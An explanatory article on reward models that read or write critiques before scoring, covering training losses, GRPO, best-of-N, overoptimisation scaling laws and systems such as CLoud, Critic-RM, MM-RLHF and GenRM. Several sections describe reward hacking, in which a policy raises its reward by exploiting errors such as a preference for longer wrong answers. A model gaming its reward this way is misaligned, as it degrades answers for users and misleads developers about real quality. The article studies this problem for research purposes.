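# Written critiques in reward models and in the training loop

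## How reward models work and where a critique can enter

A reward model provides the training signal for a language model, called the policy, by scoring or ranking its answers. Developers train chat assistants this way because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and human graders are too slow and too expensive to read everything a policy writes during training. Most reward models give each answer a single number. Other systems use a critique, a written assessment of an answer's merits and faults. Some reward models write or read a critique before they score, some judges reason in text and then state a verdict, and in some training loops the policy receives the critique and revises its answer.

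Researchers claim that critiques make the reward more accurate and harder for a policy to exploit. A system can achieve the first without the second. An ordinary reward model, which uses no written critiques, shows why.

### From a preference to a number

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair is one prompt with two answers, one of them labelled as better. Usually a person reads both answers and picks one, as *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes, though a language model can also do this. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. The result is a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y, gives a score r(x, y) in a single pass, and writes no text.

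No labeller ever supplied that number. The labels only record which answer won, so training needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It puts the probability that the better answer y+ beats the worse answer y- at σ(r(x, y+) - r(x, y-)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^-z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the loss

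-log σ(r(x, y+) - r(x, y-))

averaged over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model gives the better answer 1.2 and the worse one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted preference is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the predicted preference would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and the training step would push the scores with more than twice the force.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The loss also doesn't depend on why labellers preferred an answer. If longer answers won more often in the data, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, even if no labeller cared about length.

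In one example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a publicly available reward model scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong, and it scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence, which added a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer has a 46% chance of beating the longer wrong one.

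### Two uses of the score

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the standard objective as the expected reward minus a constant times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's.

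A common method today is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt and the reward model scores each. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, so it doesn't need that network. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often samples far more answers per prompt than other methods do, because an answer's advantage is measured only against the other answers in its group.

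Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small gaps between scores. If the three answers about the cat formed a GRPO group, the mean would be 4.54 and the standard deviation 0.09. The correct answer would get an advantage of -0.65, the short wrong one -0.76 and the long wrong one +1.41. A difference of 0.18 points, which looks like noise, would train the policy to write the long wrong answer more often and the correct one less often.

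### Overoptimisation

When training repeatedly reinforces errors like this one, the result is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model only to score the results.

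Under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Simple formulas fit the gold curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score follows d(α - βd) under best-of-N and d(α - β log d) under reinforcement learning, where α stands for the early gain and β for how quickly exploitation reduces it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

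Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. In this set-up, the KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to the policy leaving the range of answers on which the proxy was trained. If the proxy were only the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation would waste some effort on the noise, but the gold score would still rise slowly. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, for instance, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes at lengths where longer answers are no longer better. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments.

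Their gold model is a reward model rather than a person, and it may share errors with the proxies because they all use the same architecture. They also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned against extrapolating to stronger policies.

More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that square root rises by only about 40% over the whole range. They selected and reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written, so the result still needs to be tested on a policy that is learning. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as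 well, but under either law extra labels are an expensive way to improve the policy.

### What a critique might add

Aouad and colleagues' theory treats comparisons as the only source of information about quality. But a reward model starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, and the hope is that writing a critique brings more of that knowledge into the score. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) describe a system that writes a critique before it scores an answer. They argue that a classic reward model has to do all its reasoning about an answer in one pass through the network. To catch the entanglement error, such a model must retrieve what the thought experiment is about, compare that with the answer and weigh the mistake, all without writing out intermediate steps.

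The other complaint is that nobody can see the reasons behind a score. A reader cannot tell from a score of 4.47 whether the reward model failed to detect the wrong word or detected it and gave it little weight. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists poor interpretability among the limits of scalar rewards. A critique gives readers text to examine, though the score need not follow from it.

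Ankner and colleagues observed in 2024 that language models prompted to act as judges were generally worse than scalar reward models at picking the better of two answers, even though the judges write out their reasoning. This was an early reason to doubt that written critiques would help.

Critiques began as an aid to human graders. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. They worried that a policy could learn to produce answers that look good to a hurried grader. Graders who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than graders who worked alone. To check that graders weren't just accepting bad criticisms, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Graders found the planted flaw 45% of the time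 with help and 27% without. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without).

Saunders and colleagues also found that the same models could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to say what the flaw was, and saw no clear sign of this gap closing in larger models. A critique can therefore omit information the model has about an answer's quality, which is a drawback for any system that bases its score on the critique. The researchers also had models rewrite their summaries using a critique. This beat rewriting without one only when the model first sampled several critiques and kept the best, and using the same amount of compute to sample several direct rewrites looked at least as good.

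Later work gave the critiques to models instead of human graders. For example, the prompt might be "What does Schrödinger's cat illustrate?" and the answer "Quantum entanglement: the cat is both alive and dead until observed." A good critique would be "The answer names the wrong concept. The example is about superposition, whereas entanglement links the states of separate particles." Such a critique can enter in three places.

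- Before the score. A critique-then-score reward model computes its number from the prompt, the answer and the critique, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, c). The Bradley-Terry loss still applies. With luck the answer now scores well below the correct one instead of 0.01 below it.
- As the judge's reasoning. A generative judge is a language model that writes the critique and then carries on to a verdict in words, such as "2 out of 10" or "the other answer is better". It has no separate scoring layer.
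- As advice. The policy reads the critique and writes a new answer, this time about superposition. Developers can train the policy on the revision, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model revise its answers against written principles. They can also train a critic, a model whose job is to write critiques, by checking whether its advice leads to better revisions.

The harm from a bad critique depends on where it enters. A critique that wrongly labels entanglement as correct may lead the reward model to score the wrong answer higher, or the judge to pick it. Either error then enters the policy's training through the reward. A bad critique given as advice can directly turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

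### Accuracy and exploitability need different tests

Four tests recur in the research on critiques.

- RewardBench consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in the categories chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, and guessing gives 50%.
- RM-Bench looks for sensitivity to small errors and resistance to style. Each prompt comes with a right and a wrong answer in three styles each, which makes nine comparisons. The hard ones set a plain correct answer against a more elaborate wrong one, and in 2024 a leading reward model scored 46.6% when style pulled the wrong way, which is worse than guessing.
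- JudgeBench, in the description that *AdaJudge* (2026) gives, tests judges on objective correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
- Arena-Hard has 500 open-ended prompts modelled on real use. A judge model compares a system's answers with those of a reference model and reports how often the system wins.

The first three measure accuracy on answers written beforehand. During training, a policy keeps producing new answers and drifts towards those that the reward model overrates. A reward model could rank 95% of a benchmark's pairs correctly and still have a flaw that a policy can exploit on every prompt. Measuring exploitability requires training a policy against the reward and scoring its answers throughout training with a gold judge, a stronger evaluator that isn't used in the reward, to check whether a higher reward still means a better answer.

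A reward model's accuracy has some bearing on how well it stands up to optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs stand up equally well, regardless of their size and amount of data. But they compared only scalar models from one family, all with labels from one gold model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor with one right answer among four, that scores on their benchmark closely tracked best-of-N results. In reinforcement learning, however, the top scorer could produce a poor policy if it came from a different model family than the policy. Neither result covers a reward model whose score depends on text it has just written.

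Best-of-N on Arena-Hard falls between the two kinds of test because it puts only a little pressure on the reward model. Choosing the best of 16 answers shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of about 1.8, compared with about 10 for the best of 60,000 in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, and the policy is not updated between prompts. A higher win rate at N = 16 is therefore mostly evidence about the reward model's accuracy.

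## Reward models that score an answer after a critique

The first reward models to use critiques still produced a single score and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, but they read a critique of the answer before scoring it. Four projects from 2024 and early 2025 established this approach. They differ mainly in where the critiques come from, and much of their success or failure depends on that source.

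### A critique from another model

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, tried the simplest version. The reward model itself writes nothing. A separate language model, the critic, reads a prompt with one answer and writes a short paragraph on how helpful and correct the answer is. The critic sees neither the competing answer nor the human label. The researchers appended each critique to its answer and trained a scalar reward model on the longer text, with the loss

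-log σ(r(x, y+, c+) - r(x, y-, c-) - m)

where c+ and c- are the critiques of the better and the worse answer. The margin m forces the two scores further apart when the labeller thought the better answer was clearly better. Labellers rated only 13% of the pairs above "slightly better". To score a new answer, the same critic has to write a critique of it first.

Critics can differ a lot on the same answer. One prompt asked for uses for a paperclip, and the labeller's preferred answer suggested holding papers together, marking pages and making a zipper pull. Cohere's Command R+ described the ideas as creative and practical. Meta's small LLaMA2-7B-Chat criticised the list as too general. GPT-4-Turbo also criticised it as shallow, but named missing uses, such as opening a phone's SIM card tray. A reward model has to learn how harsh its critic usually is, so Ye and colleagues used the same critic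 in training and testing.

The training used about 5,000 human-labelled pairs, six critics and three starting models. Two were base models, trained only to predict text. The third, Command R, had already been through fine-tuning and preference training. The table gives percent accuracy on the four RewardBench categories and on PandaLM, a separate test of 762 prompts with human labels.

| Starting model | Critic | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | PandaLM |
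|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B base | none | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B base | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 | 39.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B base | GPT-4-Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 | 42.1 |
| Command 35B base | none | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 36.8 |
| Command 35B base | GPT-4-Turbo | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 | 50.7 |
| Command R 35B | none | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 | 63.4 |
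| Command R 35B | Command R+ | 30.7 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 72.8 | 52.8 |
| Command R 35B | GPT-4-Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 51.3 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as critic, both base models improved in every column. Ye and colleagues report average RewardBench gains of 0.16 and 0.14, but weighting their four category scores equally gives gains of only 8.3 and 11.5 points. The smaller model's Reasoning score improved the most, by 20 points.

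Critiques from a weak model can make a reward model less accurate. LLaMA2-7B-Chat's critiques pushed the 7B reward model below 50%, worse than guessing, on hard chat, safety and reasoning. For Command R, five of the six critics lowered the average. GPT-4-Turbo's critiques raised it slightly and helped on hard chat, but they lowered reasoning accuracy from 0.903 to 0.871. All six critics lowered Command R's PandaLM score by at least eight points. Ye and colleagues suspect that Command R had already learned to judge answers from its earlier preference training, which left little for a critique to add.

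Nearly every score in the Chat column is far below 50%, so the reward models trained on 5,000 pairs had learned to prefer the worse answer on easy chat prompts. Training on more pairs fixed this and raised Chat accuracy to 91%.

The best-known claim from these experiments is that one good critique is worth about 40 preference pairs. It is based on a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4-Turbo critiques, which beat one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. The ratio depends heavily on which model writes the critiques. With Command R+ critiques, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 pairs without critiques, a ratio of 18 to one. The ratio was about 12 to one for Command R and LLaMA2-70B-Chat.

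"One critique" also understates the number, since each training pair carries two. More importantly, GPT-4-Turbo critiqued every answer in the test, so one reward model scored answers using critiques from a much stronger model while the other had none. The figure of 40 therefore doesn't reflect only a reduction in training labels. The advantage from Command R+ critiques had mostly disappeared by 200,000 pairs, except on hard chat.

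Ye and colleagues tested whether critiques help a reward model reason or just pass on a stronger model's judgments. They prompted Command R+ to score each answer from 0 to 10 and counted how often the better answer scored higher. They treated this accuracy as a ceiling for what a reward model could learn by copying Command R+. It was 28% on hard chat and 7% on reasoning, far below the accuracy of reward models given its critiques. When Command R+ was asked for a critique before the score, its accuracy on reasoning rose to 37%.

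But this control is weak. Many of the errors on Reasoning were ties, in which Command R+ gave both answers the same score, and the researchers counted ties as failures. Breaking ties at random would have produced a much higher figure. Training a reward model on Command R+'s preferences without any critiques would have been a better test, but the researchers didn't do this. The experiments show that critiques add something to a whole-number score from 0 to 10, which is easy to improve on.

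Ye and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these reward models, which they list as a limitation. They relied on earlier work suggesting that stronger reward models lead to better policies.

### CLoud: one model that writes and scores

The method above needs a second model whenever it scores an answer. Ankner and colleagues moved the critic inside the reward model. Their system, CLoud (short for Critique-out-Loud), is one network with two output layers, or "heads". The original next-word layer writes the critique, and the reward head then turns the prompt, answer and critique into a number.

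Training starts from preference pairs in which each answer comes with a critique by a stronger model, here Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. It has three steps.

1. The model learns to write critiques by imitating the stronger model's. The loss, L_SFT, is the negative log probability of each word in those critiques, added up. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce given text.)
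2. The fine-tuned model writes a new critique of every answer in the training set. These replace the stronger model's critiques.
3. The developers add the reward head and train the whole network on L_RM + λ·L_SFT. L_RM is the Bradley-Terry loss computed on r(x, y, c), and λ sets how much the critique-writing loss counts.

The second term stays in the third step so that the model doesn't forget how to write critiques while it learns to score. The best value of λ was 1.25 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

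CLoud's average RewardBench accuracy was 4.65 percentage points higher than a scalar reward model's at 8B and 5.84 points higher at 70B. On chat and safety, the 8B CLoud model beat the 70B scalar one. When Ankner and colleagues used the same reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on Arena-Hard, the gains in win rate were much smaller, at 1.84 points for the 8B model and 0.89 for the 70B. Win rates varied a good deal with the answers sampled, so the researchers averaged over four sets of answers.

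The results depend on the second training step, because a reward model trained on another model's critiques can do worse than one that uses no critiques. Ankner and colleagues also trained reward heads directly on Llama-3.1-405B's critiques. This lowered best-of-16 win rate by 3.31 points at 8B and 1.56 at 70B, and RewardBench accuracy by 5.60 and 3.03 points. Subtracting these losses from the gains above puts the 8B model about 1 point below the plain scalar model on RewardBench and 1.5 points below it in best-of-16. The 70B model stays ahead on RewardBench but falls 0.7 points behind in best-of-16.

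Ankner and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between training and use. In the cat example from earlier, Llama-3.1-405B would probably flag "entanglement" as an error every time, and a reward head trained on its critiques would learn that a critique without a complaint means a sound answer. An 8B model misses more errors. If it approved the entanglement answer, this reward head would treat the approval as evidence that the answer was sound. The 8B model's own critiques contain many such misses, so a head trained on them can learn to give approving critiques less weight.

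A reward head can give a critique so little weight that the score no longer follows from it. In one randomly chosen example, the prompt asked for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The right answer is -2. The rejected answer made a sign error and arrived at -1, which is wrong because twice the reciprocal of -1 is -2, and one less than that is -3. The 8B CLoud model's critique missed the error, called -1 "the only valid solution", and recommended checking the result. It criticised the right answer for not explaining negative numbers to readers who might not know them. The reward head still scored the right answer higher, at 0.0027 against -0.0149, but under the Bradley-Terry formula that gap amounts to a 50.4% preference.

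Accuracy benchmarks count this pair as a success. Somebody who read the critiques to understand the scores would come away with the wrong explanation.

Another weakness of the win rates is that the same model, Llama-3.1-405B, chose the better answer in each training pair, wrote the original critiques and judged the Arena-Hard comparisons. A CLoud model may have learned some of that judge's preferences from the critiques, including preferences that people don't share. RewardBench's labels came from elsewhere, so the accuracy gains are more trustworthy than the win rates in this respect. Neither test shows whether a policy could learn to exploit CLoud.

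### Critic-RM: a model that learns from its own critiques

CLoud still needs a stronger model to write the first set of critiques, which a developer with the strongest available model doesn't have. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe Critic-RM, a version that learns only from its own critiques and from preference labels.

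The starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes ten critiques of each answer in a pair, each with a score from 1 to 10. The pair stays in the training set if the better answer has the higher average score. Otherwise the pair is dropped along with all its critiques. For example, if the right answer about the cat averaged 7.4, the pair would stay if the wrong answer averaged 6.1 but not if it averaged 7.8. These scores are used only for filtering, and the reward head later learns to produce its own scores.

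The model then improves the critiques that remain. In one variant, it reads all ten and summarises them, since a summary should keep the common complaints and drop the occasional mistakes. In the other, it grades its own critiques from 1 to 10 and keeps the top two.

The filter has a drawback that Yu and colleagues don't discuss at length. It removes the pairs on which the model's judgment differs from the label, and some of those must be the pairs from which the model could have learned the most. The filter also doesn't separate good reasons from bad ones, so a critique that praises the right answer for its length passes as easily as one that praises it for being right. Even so, training without the filter gave worse results, especially on hard chat.

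Training combines two losses whose balance changes over time:

λ(t)·L_critique + (1 - λ(t))·L_reward

The critique loss has weight λ and the reward loss has weight 1 − λ. Critique writing benefits from several passes over varied examples, whereas reward models tend to overfit after one. So λ stays at 1 for the first pass, and the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass, λ falls steadily to 0.1. Keeping λ constant, or training the reward first, lowered accuracy.

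The upper end of the headline gain of 3.7 to 7.3% comes from a comparison with Llama-3.1-405B prompted as a judge. Against a scalar reward model trained on the same pairs, the relative gain is 3.7% (3.2 percentage points) for the summary variant and 4.7% (4.1 points) for the ranking variant. Yu and colleagues also retrained the two earlier designs on their own data and starting model, which gives a fairer comparison than the original papers allow.

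| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Method of Ye and colleagues | 97.6 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| CLoud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summaries | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

CLoud beat a scalar model by 5.84 points at 70B in its own paper, but by only 1.2 in Yu and colleagues' comparison. They had an interest in their own method and may have tuned CLoud less carefully. But they also started from an already instruction-trained model, and the result fits Ye and colleagues' finding with Command R that critiques add less when the starting model is better at judging.

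More than half of Critic-RM's improvement came from the safety category, where accuracy rose by over ten points. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. Nvidia's Nemotron-RM, a much larger scalar model with 340 billion parameters, scored 92.0 on the same benchmark, so scalar models were still competitive.

The gain carried over to other tests. On CrossEval, which includes tasks that mix skills such as coding and reasoning, the scalar model averaged 70.1%, CLoud 72.0% and the two Critic-RM variants 73.0% and 74.7%. The prompted 405B judge, which has almost six times as many parameters, still scored highest at 75.2%. Both Critic-RM variants also picked better answers than the scalar model in best-of-16 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts. Yu and colleagues didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning either, although they list reward hacking among the weaknesses of scalar models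 that motivated the work.

### MM-RLHF: starting from human reasons

The critiques described so far all came from models. In early trials, Ye and colleagues had also trained on a small number of human critiques and found them slightly better than GPT-4-Turbo's. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected enough human critiques to test this properly in *MM-RLHF*, which covers models that answer questions about images and videos. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking answers and writing down their reasons, which produced over 120,000 comparison pairs. A single question with a long answer could take more than eight minutes to annotate.

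The reward model has 7 billion parameters and the same two heads as CLoud. Zhang and colleagues first trained it to reproduce the annotators' rationales. These were accurate but terse, and they proved to be poor examples for learning to write critiques. The team then had GPT-4o expand each rationale into a fuller critique, with strict instructions not to add claims.

The researchers tested the reward model on 170 held-out pairs. It picked the better answer 75% of the time when trained to score without a critique, 79% when trained on the raw rationales, and 85% when trained on the expanded rationales. The difference between the first two results is about seven pairs, which could easily be chance. On a stricter measure, which requires every pair for a given question to be ranked correctly, the figures were 50%, 57% and 67%.

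Zhang and colleagues then replaced the model's critiques with the annotators' rationales at the moment of scoring, and accuracy rose to 93%. They take this as evidence that the quality of the critique limits the reward model. That is partly right, but the annotators had also ranked the answers, and a rationale such as "misreads the chart, worse than the others" reveals their verdict. The 93% therefore shows that the reward head uses critiques well, but it probably overstates the accuracy that an independent critic could achieve.

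The breakdown by category supports the point about quality more convincingly. On questions with short answers, accuracy was 79% without a critique, 71% with the model's own critiques, and 100% with the human rationales. The model's critiques were bad enough to make scoring worse. On safety questions, accuracy stayed between 66 and 69% in every condition, even with human rationales. This is a puzzling contrast with Critic-RM's large gain on safety.

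Zhang and colleagues trained the reward head on the expanded human rationales and used the model's own critiques only to score new answers. They did this because the model's critiques are noisy early in training. CLoud scored several points lower when trained this way. It avoids the noise by teaching the model to write critiques before teaching it to score, so a version of MM-RLHF with CLoud's second step might have done better on short answers.

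This project did use its reward model to train policies, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without sampling new answers during training. In most of this work, people had chosen the winners, and the reward model's scores only set how much each pair counted, with more weight for pairs whose two answers scored far apart. This gave the policy little opportunity to find answers that fool the reward model. In another experiment, the policy generated eight answers to each question and the reward model ranked them to create new DPO pairs. Better reward models gave marginally better policies, but the results were far worse than with pairs ranked by people.

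### Averaging over several critiques

A critique is a sample from a language model, so the score that depends on it is partly luck. The obvious remedy is to sample N critiques of the same answer, score the answer after each and take the mean:

r(x, y) = [r(x, y, c₁) + … + r(x, y, c_N)] / N

Suppose that four critiques of the correct answer about the cat lead to scores of 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.2, the last because the critique reports an error that isn't there. Four critiques of the entanglement answer lead to 0.3, 0.1, 1.2 and 0.4, and the 1.2 comes from a critique that missed the error. With one critique per answer, the correct answer wins in 10 of the 16 possible pairings. With all four scores averaged, it wins by 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging reduces the effect of random mistakes like these, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the critiques share. If the critic usually misses the error,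 the entanglement answer's scores might be 1.2, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.1, which average 0.9, and the wrong answer wins.

Averaging over several critiques helps only a little in practice. Ankner and colleagues averaged over up to 16 critiques and found an improvement only in RewardBench's reasoning category, of at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. With the 8B model, accuracy improved steadily only on answers one or two sentences long. On longer solutions, using more than eight critiques made accuracy worse, probably because the model's critiques of a long solution tend to miss the same step.

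Best-of-N selection among 16 answers was no better when the system wrote 16 critiques of each answer instead of one. That is 256 critiques per prompt instead of 16.

Yu and colleagues got somewhat better results with 32 critiques per answer. Overall accuracy rose by 0.9 points for CLoud and for the summary variant of Critic-RM, and by 0.5 points for the ranking variant, with most of the gains in reasoning and safety. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy fall, which they attributed to occasional inaccurate critiques in the sample. A single critique from their model was already fairly reliable, so sampling more mainly added chances for error.

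### What has replaced the design

Later papers on reward models for images and video call this design "semi-scalar" and rarely use it. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) compared the main types of reward model on video, and the MM-RLHF model was the only semi-scalar one. *MSRL* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into those that output a score directly and those that generate text, with no category in between.

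Some developers went back to plain scalar models. *BaseReward* (2025) compares all three types for images and chooses the scalar one, partly because a badly trained critic limits everything after it. A generative judge with long reasoning was clearly better on coding and safety, but the scalar model matched or beat it in most other areas. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) similarly argues that semi-scalar models depend heavily on the quality of the critique and remain unsatisfactory even with human-annotated data. Both papers present their own scalar models, so they aren't neutral, but the results from Ye, Ankner and Zhang and their colleagues support the point about critique quality.

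The larger trend has been towards generative judges. Wu describes an intermediate form, GenRM, which prompts the model to say whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. DeepSeek-GRM, a more general judge, writes its own principles for each task before it scores. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to improve generative reward models.

One reason for the change is that CLoud, Critic-RM and MM-RLHF all learn to write critiques by imitation. The Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the network that both heads share, but the critique is already fixed text when the score is computed, so nothing directly rewards the model for writing a critique that leads to the right ranking. Critic-RM's filter approximates such a reward by discarding pairs the model misjudged. A generative judge can be trained with reinforcement learning on whether its verdict was correct, and that reward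 applies to both the critique and the verdict.

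## Judges that reason in text and then give a verdict

A generative judge gives its verdict in words. The policy's training algorithm needs numbers, so developers have to convert that verdict into a reward.

### From a verdict to a reward

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes GenRM, a system that scores an answer by the model's confidence that it is correct. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. GenRM ends its critique with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. The researchers average this probability over 32 critiques of each answer.

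In one example from the GenRM paper, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and instead pays $10 for Netflix plus a bundle of two services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off. The solution being scored used $8 as the price of the bundle instead of $16, so its answer was $42 in savings instead of $34. A scalar verifier gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. GenRM's critiques pointed out that the solution had missed the word "each", and its averaged score was 0.0015.

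GenRM, with 9 billion parameters, raised the share of grade-school maths problems solved from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Part of that rise comes from having many solutions to choose from, which would also help a scalar verifier. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a verifier's confidence directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, on tasks where the verifier can compare the answer with a reference.

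A simpler method is to have the judge write a score, such as "7 out of 10", and extract it with a program. Whole-number scores often tie, and GRPO gives tied answers the same advantage, so the policy learns nothing about which of them is better.

Many judges compare two answers instead, since differences are easier to see side by side. But GRPO needs a score for every answer in a group. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge, RRM, that gets these scores from a tournament. The answers play matches, the judge picks each winner, and the Elo system from chess turns the results into ratings. Before a match between answers with ratings R₁ and R₂, the first answer's expected result is

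E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ - R₁)/400))

If it wins, its rating rises by 32(1 - E₁) and the loser's falls by the same amount, so beating a stronger opponent raises its rating more. The 32 is a common setting in chess.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about Schrödinger's cat. A is short and correct, B is short but has the wrong answer, "entanglement", C has the same mistake but is longer, and D is correct but rambling. All four start with a rating of 1000, and the judge makes one error, preferring C to D.

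| Match | Winner | Winner's new rating | Loser's new rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | 1016 | 984 |
| C against D | C | 1016 | 984 |
| A against C | A | 1032 | 1000 |
| D against B | D | 1000 | 968 |
| A against D | A | 1046.5 | 985.5 |
| C against B | C | 1014.5 | 953.5 |

The final ratings have a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 34.5. GRPO gives A an advantage of +1.35, C +0.42, D -0.42 and B -1.35. The policy is trained most strongly toward A, the best answer, but because of the judge's one error it also learns to write C, the long wrong answer, more often and D, the rambling correct one, less often. If the judge had decided that match correctly, C and D would have exactly swapped ratings.

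This conversion discards how clearly an answer won. RRM also has to pick a winner every time, so four equally good answers would still get different ratings, and GRPO would train on those differences.

In the published set-up, each of eight answers is compared with four randomly chosen others. This takes 32 judgments per prompt, more than the 28 in a full round robin, so some pairs must be judged more than once. Best-of-N needs only a winner, and a knockout tournament finds one with N - 1 judgments. When the 32-billion-parameter RRM chose among eight solutions to maths problems, accuracy was 90.0% with the knockout and 90.3% with Elo.

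### Rewarding the verdict

Preference datasets record which answer won but rarely why, so a judge has few human critiques to imitate. Reinforcement learning can train the judge without them, because the preference label is enough to grade its verdict.

The judge now takes the policy's place in GRPO. It writes several critiques of the same preference pair, each ending in a verdict, and a program gives +1 to each verdict that matches the label and -1 to the others. If six of eight verdicts match, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the six correct outputs each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two wrong ones each get -1.73. If all eight verdicts match, every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal.

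Some developers use rewards of 1 and 0 instead. Once GRPO has standardised the rewards, both schemes give identical advantages. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for wrong verdicts when training an 8-billion-parameter judge. Accuracy fell from 73.4 to 70.8% on RM-Bench and from 48.3 to 42.0% on a test of 205 pairs, but rose from 42.0 to 44.9% on JudgeBench. They concluded that the penalty slightly hurts performance. If they standardised rewards in the usual way, though, both judges had the same training signal and the differences are due to chance. Gaps of two or three points between other judges may often be due to chance too.

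Like Critic-RM's filter, this reward does not depend on the reasons given. A judge that guesses at random between two answers gets +1 half the time.

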